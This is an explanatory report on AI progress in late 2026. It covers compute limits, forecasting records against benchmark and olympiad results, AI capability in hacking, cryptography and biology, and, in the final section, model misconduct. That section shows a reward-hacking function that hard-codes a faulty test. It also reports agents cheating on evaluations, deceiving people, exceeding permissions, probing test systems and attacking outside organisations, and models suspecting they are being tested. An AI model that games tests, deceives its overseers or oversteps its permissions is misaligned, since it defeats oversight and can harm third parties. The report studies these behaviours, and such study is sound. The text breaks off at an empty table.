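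**Computing power.** Extra AI researchers are of little use without chips to test their ideas on. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four leading AI companies to estimate whether more research labour can make up for less computing. It can in one version of their model, but in the other, which accounts for how large frontier models have become, the two are complements, so extra labour achieves little without extra computing.

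An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power is scarce. In August, new security rules cut the processors allocated to one type of training experiment on Astra-class models by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, though perhaps less valuable ones. However, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

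**Time for experiments.** Some training runs take weeks, however quickly an agent writes the code. If a project needs ten days of preparation and 20 days of running, removing all the preparation makes it only 1.5 times as fast. Researchers can run more experiments in parallel only if they have more chips. OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August, which may be partly due to agents, but the company's computing capacity had also grown a great deal. Agents can save some time by spotting failing runs early, which is the task they succeed at most often.

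**Research judgment.** Someone must decide which ideas get computing power. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote up to August was high-level planning, and more than half of their successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. Staff interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". METR's finding that models designed no useful evaluations is consistent with that criticism.

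But the weakness may be shrinking. The same staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

### The fast view and the gradual view

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* defends the fast view, arguing that a software-only route to an intelligence explosion is coherent and consistent with the evidence. It judges that productivity gains have not reached the necessary threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Some industry leaders also take the prospect seriously. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as a leading concern in September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how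 AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned the same month that accelerating progress was creating new dangers.

The gradual view relies on the arithmetic of the release example. Demirer and colleagues cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones, who argue that large gains on individual tasks need not produce equally large gains in total output. Their argument is about the whole economy but also applies to a laboratory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how shortages of human labour, computing or data could each weaken the feedback loop. OpenAI takes a similar position on the present in its September report. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

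The two views differ most on how soon AI will take over those remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology, getting more AI work out of each chip and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. If research needs every kind of task, the first effect alone soon reaches a limit, as with the team that could never exceed 1.56 times its old rate. The second effect raises that limit. The model leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so it can't show whether removing the human bottleneck would be enough.

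A single estimate of 1.9 times the old pace fits both views, because it shows that progress has sped up but not whether it will keep accelerating. If later assessments found three and then five times the old pace without a matching increase in computing, that would favour the fast view. If the figure stayed near two while agents took over more of the work, that would favour the gradual view.

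## Forecasts compared with results

Most people who forecast AI's progress in mathematics before 2025 expected it to be slower than it was. This matters for policy because safeguards take time to prepare. But some predictions about coding scores and AI's effects on work were too optimistic.

### The MATH contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest to forecast AI's best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of school-competition problems on which the best score was then about 7%. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the actual best score was 50.3%. They predicted about 52% for June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time, but AI passed that level two years early.

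The first miss was partly bad luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecast was due. The prizes were also small, averaging about $20 per person per question, so forecasters may not have tried hard. But Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and it gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

The contest also included a safety-related benchmark, which tests how well image classifiers handle pictures altered to fool them. It was the only one of the four on which first-year progress was slower than predicted, with a score of 66.6% against a forecast of 70.4%.

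Forecasts improved after that surprise. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered personal forecasts for June 2023. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the best MATH score that June was 69.6%, slightly below the median forecast. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt overall, but Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated one benchmark. Two results are too few to establish anyone's skill, but they suggest that people can forecast benchmark scores a year ahead once they have seen how fast scores can change.

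### Olympiad gold

The best-known forecast of olympiad gold is a bet between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold at an olympiad between 2022 and 2025, within the contest's time limits, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Both thought it unlikely, but AI reached gold in July 2025, and Christiano conceded.

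Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, and it did not do so in any of them. The hardest problem was normally Problem 6, which AI failed to solve in 2025. In 2024, AlphaProof solved Problem 6 but not Problem 3, which counted as the hardest that year under the bet's rules because it was a combinatorics problem and Problem 6 was an algebra problem.

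On the Manifold page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano attributed the low estimate partly to a tendency to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. Christiano had thought gold would most likely come from a traditional theorem prover in a year when solving four problems was enough. Instead, language models writing ordinary prose solved five.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions. According to the institute's 2025 review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across the olympiad and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability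 of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%. These four results aren't independent, because all of them depended on better language models.

The median forecast on Metaculus shows how little warning the crowd gave:

| Date of forecast | Predicted year of gold | Predicted wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | 22 years | 4 years |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 7 years | 3 years |
| July 2023 | 2028 | 5 years | 2 years |
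| July 2024 | 2026 | 2 years | 1 year |

The crowd kept correcting its forecast in the right direction, but every time it expected at least twice the actual wait.

Even people close to the work were surprised. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's gold-level IMO score, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that in his first week at the company he thought gold was "really unlikely in 2025". In prediction markets, the chance of gold fell from about 50% to about 26% shortly before the announcement, because no company had reported trying. It then rose to 93%. Some people did expect the result, including the forum user who wrote *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*.

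Just before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve at least three problems. It gave a 5% chance that one would solve Problem 3 or 6, or find a qualitatively creative solution. Two models solved Problem 3, although it was unusually easy that year. Epoch AI also gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results, but Google entered Deep Think instead, so that forecast cannot be scored.

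The wording of a question also matters. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* counted only models that were public before the olympiad, and it resolved to "No". Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows trades in another market, where a share that would pay $1 for "Yes" sold for a tenth of a cent. That market depended on two specific prizes, so its price shouldn't be read as a forecast of AI's ability.

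### How to score a forecast

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is

−log₂(probability given to what happened),

measured in bits. Lower is better under both rules, and in the long run forecasters get their best average score by giving their honest probabilities.

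The table applies both rules to olympiad gold by 2025, with a forecast of 50% for comparison.

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 bits |
| Christiano, 8% | 0.85 | 3.6 bits |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.71 | 2.6 bits |
| Coin toss, 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 bit |

Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of reaching gold and Christiano gave it 8%, so when AI did reach gold, Yudkowsky's logarithmic score was better by exactly one bit. If AI had not reached gold, Christiano's score would have been better by only about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky's forecast therefore had the better expected score if the true chance was above about 12%.

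A reader who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally could now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano thought a smaller change would also be reasonable, since neither had studied the question carefully. A single result is only weak evidence that 8% was a bad estimate, because events with an 8% chance happen about one time in 12.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI soon takes over AI research, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August. The actual score was about 75%, according to *tdko's Shortform*. The benchmark's flawed tests may have capped scores slightly below 85%, but the models still scored well below what a perfect programmer could have.

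The scenario's fastest growth curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2, released that December, reached 66 minutes. The scenario's larger predictions, about automating AI research, are for 2027 and later.

Forecasts about work have also predicted faster change than occurred. Economists expected AI to save programmers a lot of time in METR's early-2025 trial, but it slowed them down. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, hospitals still relied on radiologists.

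The tournament's participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A general tendency to expect slow technological progress therefore does not fully explain why they underestimated AI.

The table lists the main forecasts and results.

| Date | Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Result |
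|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Hypermind forecasters | Best MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| February 2022 | Christiano | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | Yes |
| February 2022 | Yudkowsky | Olympiad gold by 2025 | At least 16% | Yes |
| February 2022 | Christiano | Hardest olympiad problem by 2025 | 4% | No |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Yes |
| 2022 | Experts | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | Yes |
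| Early 2025 | Economists | Change in programmers' task times | −39% | +19% |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | 85% | About 75% |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*, fastest curve | 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | 66 minutes |
| July 2025 | Epoch AI | Language model solves three olympiad problems | 60% | Yes |
| July 2025 | Epoch AI | Language model solves Problem 3 or 6, or is creative | 5% | Yes |
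| July 2025 | Market traders | Olympiad gold in 2025 | About 26% | Yes |

### Extending METR's trend

The simplest forecasting method is to assume that a trend will continue. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat this method across the 38 questions with known results. The participants' median forecasts were much more accurate than individual ones but still did not clearly beat it. The method did well partly because many of those questions concerned things that change slowly.

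METR's time horizons allow a similar test for AI, but the forecaster still has to choose which trend to extend. In January 2026, METR's data gave a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period since 2019, but much shorter ones for recent years. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put the recent figure at about 105 days. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year at the seven-month rate, compared with about 11-fold at the 105-day rate.

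On the 228-task set, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 214 minutes. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. The projected horizon after d days is

214 minutes × 2^(d ÷ doubling time).

The table gives its projected values for 5 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and for 5 March. METR itself estimated the 131-day rate for models released since 2023 and the 89-day rate for models released since 2024.

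| Doubling time | Growth per year | 5 February 2026 | 5 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 6.4 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 9.3 hours | 10.8 hours |
| 105 days | 11 times | 11.9 hours | 14.3 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 14.7 hours | 18.3 hours |

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the measured horizon for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, almost exactly what the 105-day rate predicts for February. The close match is partly luck, since the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours and includes all four February projections. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours, which would have favoured the 89-day rate, but on 3 March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. GPT-5's 214 minutes also predates this correction, so the projections may start slightly too high.

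The two main rates are easier to tell apart over a longer projection. For September 2026, doubling every seven months gives about 13 hours and doubling every 105 days gives about 49, compared with roughly 40 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure comes from a newer set of tasks, so the comparison is rougher, but the seven-month projection is too low by a factor of about three.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies would no longer be able to expand reinforcement learning quickly. The doubling time reported in November 2026 was still about 3.6 months, so growth had not yet slowed, though the prediction also covers 2027.

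METR's original trend pointed to month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, a 160-hour month is two doublings away. Models would reach it in about April 2027 at the recent pace, or about November 2027 if the doubling time is seven months. Both dates assume that the growth rate stays constant. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

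### Testing Epoch AI's prediction interval

Epoch AI fitted a trend to its capabilities index using models up to Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. The trend's 90% prediction interval should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten.

| Later model | Score | Trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 | 160.0–168.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 | 160.5–168.9 |
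| GPT-6 Astra, September | 166 | 165.6 | 162.2–171.2 |

All three scores fall within the interval, but only Astra's is a proper test, because the trend describes only models that set a record and the other two did not beat Fable 5's 162.5. That test is loose, since Astra could have been almost three months behind the trend or nearly five months ahead and still fallen within the interval.

The trend also predicts well only while the causes of progress stay much the same. Epoch AI's older trend for models without reasoning, extended to September 2026, gives a score of about 145. That is 21 points below Astra's, or about a year and a half of progress at the newer rate.

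### Why forecasts of risk are harder to check

A forecast of risk combines at least two estimates: how likely AI is to gain a dangerous ability by some date, and how likely serious harm is if it does. If the first is 10% and the second is 5%, the total risk is 0.5%. If faster progress raises the first to 40%, the total rises to 2%. Benchmark and olympiad results are a good reason to revise the first estimate but not the second, which depends on safeguards, attackers and how the AI behaves.

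Forecasts of catastrophe also get almost no feedback. If one person gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe per decade and another gives 10%, a decade without one puts the first person ahead by only 0.14 bits in logarithmic score. It would take more than seven such decades to separate them by one bit, while a single result separated the two sides of the olympiad bet by that much. If a catastrophe did happen, the score would come too late to help prevent it.

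In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy so far on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Neither people who worry about AI nor sceptics can therefore use that record to claim better judgment about catastrophe. More results will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

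Forecasters can make their views on risk easier to check by saying in advance what evidence would change them. In 2022, Christiano wrote that olympiad gold might raise the estimated chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and the chance of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. How much to change an estimate is a matter of judgment, but stating the change beforehand makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

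## Tests of dangerous uses in hacking, cryptography and biology

Olympiad medals and coding scores are a warning about misuse only if general gains in reasoning and programming also make models better at harmful tasks. The easiest test is whether scores on harmful and harmless tasks rise together, but any two skills that improved over the same two years will show this pattern, even if neither depends on the other. A stronger test is to remove dangerous material from a model's training data and measure how much of the dangerous skill remains. Trials that give some people an AI model and others only the internet can show whether the model's skill helps people. Real incidents are the most direct evidence of harm, but they provide it only after the harm has occurred.

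### Hacking and general ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, applies the time-horizon method to hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) tracks the 80% horizon. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November estimate of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. Using METR's data on software tasks, AISI calculated that the software horizon had doubled every 4.2 months over a similar period. The two horizons therefore grew at similar rates, about sixfold a year for hacking and sevenfold for software.

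Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so the tasks can no longer measure its limit. AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of them, a 32-step attack, in six of ten attempts, and another in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten. These models can evidently carry out a long attack without help, but breaking into a well-defended company is harder than these tests, in which the networks had no active defences and the attacker already had access at the start.

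Comparing models from the same period avoids the problem that everything improved at once. The US standards agency NIST published scores for seven models, most or all from 2025, on two hacking tests and several others. The table shows how closely the models' average hacking scores correlated with their other scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Test compared with hacking | Correlation |
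|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.85 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.69 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.60 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 0.58 |

With only seven models, a correlation below about 0.75 could easily be due to chance, so coding is the only skill that clearly correlates with hacking in this sample. The top model on the SMT contest came fourth in hacking, and the second-best model in hacking came sixth on the other mathematics contest. A high coding score is therefore a better reason to test a model for hacking ability than a high mathematics score.

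Results for open-weight models also suggest that hacking ability is partly separate from general ability. In May, Epoch AI found these models about four months behind the best closed models in general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put them six to seven months behind in hacking in October. The two lags would be about equal if hacking ability simply followed general ability, but the difference is small and the measurements come from different months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, put the hacking lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

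### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

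Without the filtering, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over K3. The filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Most of the gain therefore remained without the material most obviously connected to hacking, which supports the view that models gain hacking skill along with other skills. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of the test.

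According to the Kimi launch post, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains, so comparing the two models mixes the effect of the filtering with that of the extra training. Filtering the new training data could not remove what K3 had already learned about hacking in pre-training. Some of the remaining data may also have taught similar skills without being labelled as hacking. Better coding may not explain such a large jump in hacking, since the score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose only from about 56% to 61%.

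Outsiders could not check the figures at launch because Moonshot had not yet released the weights, as Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The Decoder reported that official British and American tests had found the older K3 well behind US models at exploiting software flaws. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model from scratch, one without hacking material, and have outsiders test both on hacking and ordinary coding. It would also measure how much training on the omitted material the filtered copy needed to gain the missing skill.

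### Why mathematics matters for encryption

Most encryption on the internet depends on a calculation that is easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, extremely slow to reverse. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone who can work out the primes from the product can read encrypted messages or forge signatures.

Trying each prime in turn finds a factor of 3,233 on the 16th attempt. A faster method starts with 57², which is 3,249 and exceeds 3,233 by 16, or 4². Since a² − b² always equals (a − b) × (a + b), 3,233 is (57 − 4) × (57 + 4), or 53 × 61. This method works only because the two primes are close together, and real keys use primes hundreds of digits long and far apart.

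RSA encryption relies on factoring large numbers being slow, which nobody has proved. People trust it because experts have looked for a fast method for decades without finding one. A model that finds proofs the experts missed might also find a fast way to factor. A software update could not fix RSA then, because the flaw would be in the mathematics.

An AI model had already found a weakness in a less established system. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was evaluating and that had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, had found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. For the smallest test version, the discovery cut the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed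 the weakness and withdrew the scheme.

### The lattice papers

A large quantum computer could break RSA, so governments and companies are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such computers. Much of it uses lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. A typical lattice problem is to solve a large set of equations in which every answer contains a small random error. Such equations are easy to solve without the errors. For example, 3x + 2y = 16 and x + y = 6 give x = 4 and y = 2. But no known method is fast when the errors are included and there are hundreds of unknowns.

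NIST's standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, which contain a repeating algebraic pattern that makes the encryption more efficient but might also help an attacker. ML-KEM is already in Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices by an internal Claude model. One describes a quantum attack on certain structured lattices that is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than in older attacks. An attack that is faster on huge problems can still be useless on real ones. For example, if an older attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a structure of size n and a new one takes 2 to the power 20 × (log₂ n)², the new attack is far faster at n = 4,096, with 2²⁸⁸⁰ steps against 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. But at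 n = 256, the size that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, it is far slower, with 2¹²⁸⁰ steps against 2²⁵⁶.

The numbers in that example are invented, but the real attack has the same weakness. Anthropic sent its results to several outside cryptographers two weeks before publishing them. Their assessment, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), found that the attack needs vastly more computation than older ones to break the NIST standards. Breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The cryptographers expect the attack to improve but could not say whether the improvements will ever matter in practice. They recommend continuing the move to post-quantum systems, choosing the highest practical security level and combining schemes based on different mathematics. NIST (2026) also assessed the results and remained confident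 in its standards.

The other three papers support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). CIRG regards the results as meaningful evidence for the security of mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give attackers less to exploit. Anthropic also reported no better attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems of either kind. How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly the model searched, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they attempted and how much effort they spent.

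### RSA and the undisclosed weaknesses

In November Google DeepMind announced that its agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to attack 1,024-bit RSA keys with fewer resources than before. One attack forges signatures and the other factors keys. Some systems still use this old key size. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

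Other findings are still secret. On 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum systems, and suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a report that British officials had also confirmed an undisclosed discovery.

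Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are not publishing their methods and have not named the affected systems.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects clues about the discovery. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, infers from the NSA's guidance that it may be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves. Elliptic-curve systems secure much of the web and rely on a different hard calculation from RSA. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but cryptographers use that word even for attacks that nobody can yet carry out. Matthew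 Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare and received a confidential briefing, advises people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. All three accounts suggest a weakness in elliptic curves, but they rest on inference and unnamed sources, and the NSA does not say in its guidance that any of the systems it lists is broken.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

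| System | What is known |
|---|---|
| RSA, 1,024-bit keys | Weaker than before; overdue for replacement |
| RSA, 2,048-bit keys or larger | No published practical attack by ordinary computers; may be among the undisclosed weaknesses |
| 256-bit elliptic curves | No published practical attack by ordinary computers; the most likely subject of the undisclosed findings |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Sound; the new attack is far from practical |
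| Unstructured lattices | Sound, with stronger support than before |
| HAWK | Withdrawn before becoming a standard |

Accounts of the government's response conflict. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that the administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut the research down. The NSA disputes that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The joint statement announces no pause, but the companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research would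 not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but HAWK is a good example of what such research can prevent.

### Whether models help novices in biology

A hacker can work entirely on a computer, but making a biological weapon requires laboratory work. The important measure is uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do with the internet.

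*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. One group had access to AI models and the internet, and the other had access only to the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Across all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of that time, but it does not rule out that they doubled the chance of success on a typical task.

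Models have helped more with written work. In a small trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, people using the model scored 63% on a planning task, against 25% for people with only the internet. A plan can look convincing and still fail in the laboratory, where much depends on practice that is hard to replace with text. The results of both trials are now more than a year old, so they can't show how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help, or whether better advice would make up for a lack of practice.

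Several developers added safeguards in 2025 without waiting for that evidence, because they could not rule out such help. Anthropic released Opus 4 with filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the weights, and OpenAI added safeguards to its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company had shown that a novice could succeed with its model, so the safeguards don't show that the danger was real. They are still a reasonable precaution because the possible harm is so large.

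It also does little about open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. SaferAI judged the model to be only a few months behind leading closed models on such tasks.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain first

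In October 2026, security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws before attackers found them. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. It also reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

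When defenders find a flaw first, users are protected only once they install the fix, and publishing the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose users take 14 days on average to install an update. If an attacker needs 20 days to work out an exploit from the published fix, the typical user has already updated by then. If AI cuts that to two days, the typical user is exposed for 12 days.

Firefox's developers publish some fixes in its source code before users receive the update. In a test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim. Shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users may now matter as much as finding more flaws.

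Defenders who get the best closed models early have some advantage. If hacking horizons double every 4.7 months, a lead of six to seven months lets these models handle tasks about two and a half times as long as the best open-weight models can. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious users. That is probably right over a year or more, but defenders can repair a lot of software in a few months if they use their lead.

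Defenders are less able to recover when encryption is broken, because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. If someone copies a message in 2027 that must stay secret until 2040, a method of breaking its encryption that appears in 2035 will expose it, even if its owner has since changed systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, but US agencies have until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems.

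Defenders are most likely to gain first in browsers and cloud services, where a company can find a flaw and update most users within days. Attackers have the advantage against old devices and neglected websites, which may stay vulnerable for years after a fix exists.

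## Cheating, awareness of being tested, and readable reasoning

A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for by breaking rules to finish its task. This depends on its propensity to break rules as well as its capability, so a high score in hacking or mathematics can't show whether it will. Not every developer's models have behaved worse as they became more capable, and the newest Claude models break rules far less often in tests than one released in June 2026. But they also suspect more often that they are being tested, and some new models can do much more reasoning without writing it down, so good test results are harder to trust than they used to be.

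### How training can reward cheating

Suppose a model must write a function that doubles a number. The tests require 2 to give 4, 5 to give 10 and 7 to give 15. The last test is wrong, so every correct function fails it. This one passes all three:

```
def double(n):
    if n == 7:
        return 15
    return 2 * n
```

The function checks for the input used in the faulty test and returns the answer needed to pass. This is reward hacking, because the code gets full marks without doing what the programmer wanted.

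Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards code that passes the tests, whether or not it does what the programmer intended. If a problem is too hard for the model, a shortcut may be the only attempt that passes, even when the tests are correct. If one of 16 attempts passes by cheating and the 15 honest ones fail, only the cheat earns a reward, so training makes the cheat more probable and honest code less probable.

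### Do stronger models behave worse?

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked tried to cheat in some of the institute's hacking tests. Stronger models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones, and AISI concludes that the details of training matter as well as ability. The measured rates are minimums, because AISI's monitor may miss some attempts. If stronger models hide their cheating better, their measured rates will be too low.

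A more capable model can also do more damage at the same rate of cheating. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible, and a model that persistently tried to cheat on it set off a security alert when it tried to reach the institute's own test systems. The attempt failed because those systems were well protected.

METR found similar conduct in its study of AI companies' internal agents in early 2026. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Most of the evidence so far is about models that go too far to complete a task they were given.

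The best-documented case is from July 2026, when AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst one, it tried to attack a software project unrelated to the exercise. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

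In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation and then tested eight models on 100 similar invented scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver an attack on an outsider, and the main reason in the models' chains of thought when they held back.

| Model | Attempted attacks | Main reason for holding back |
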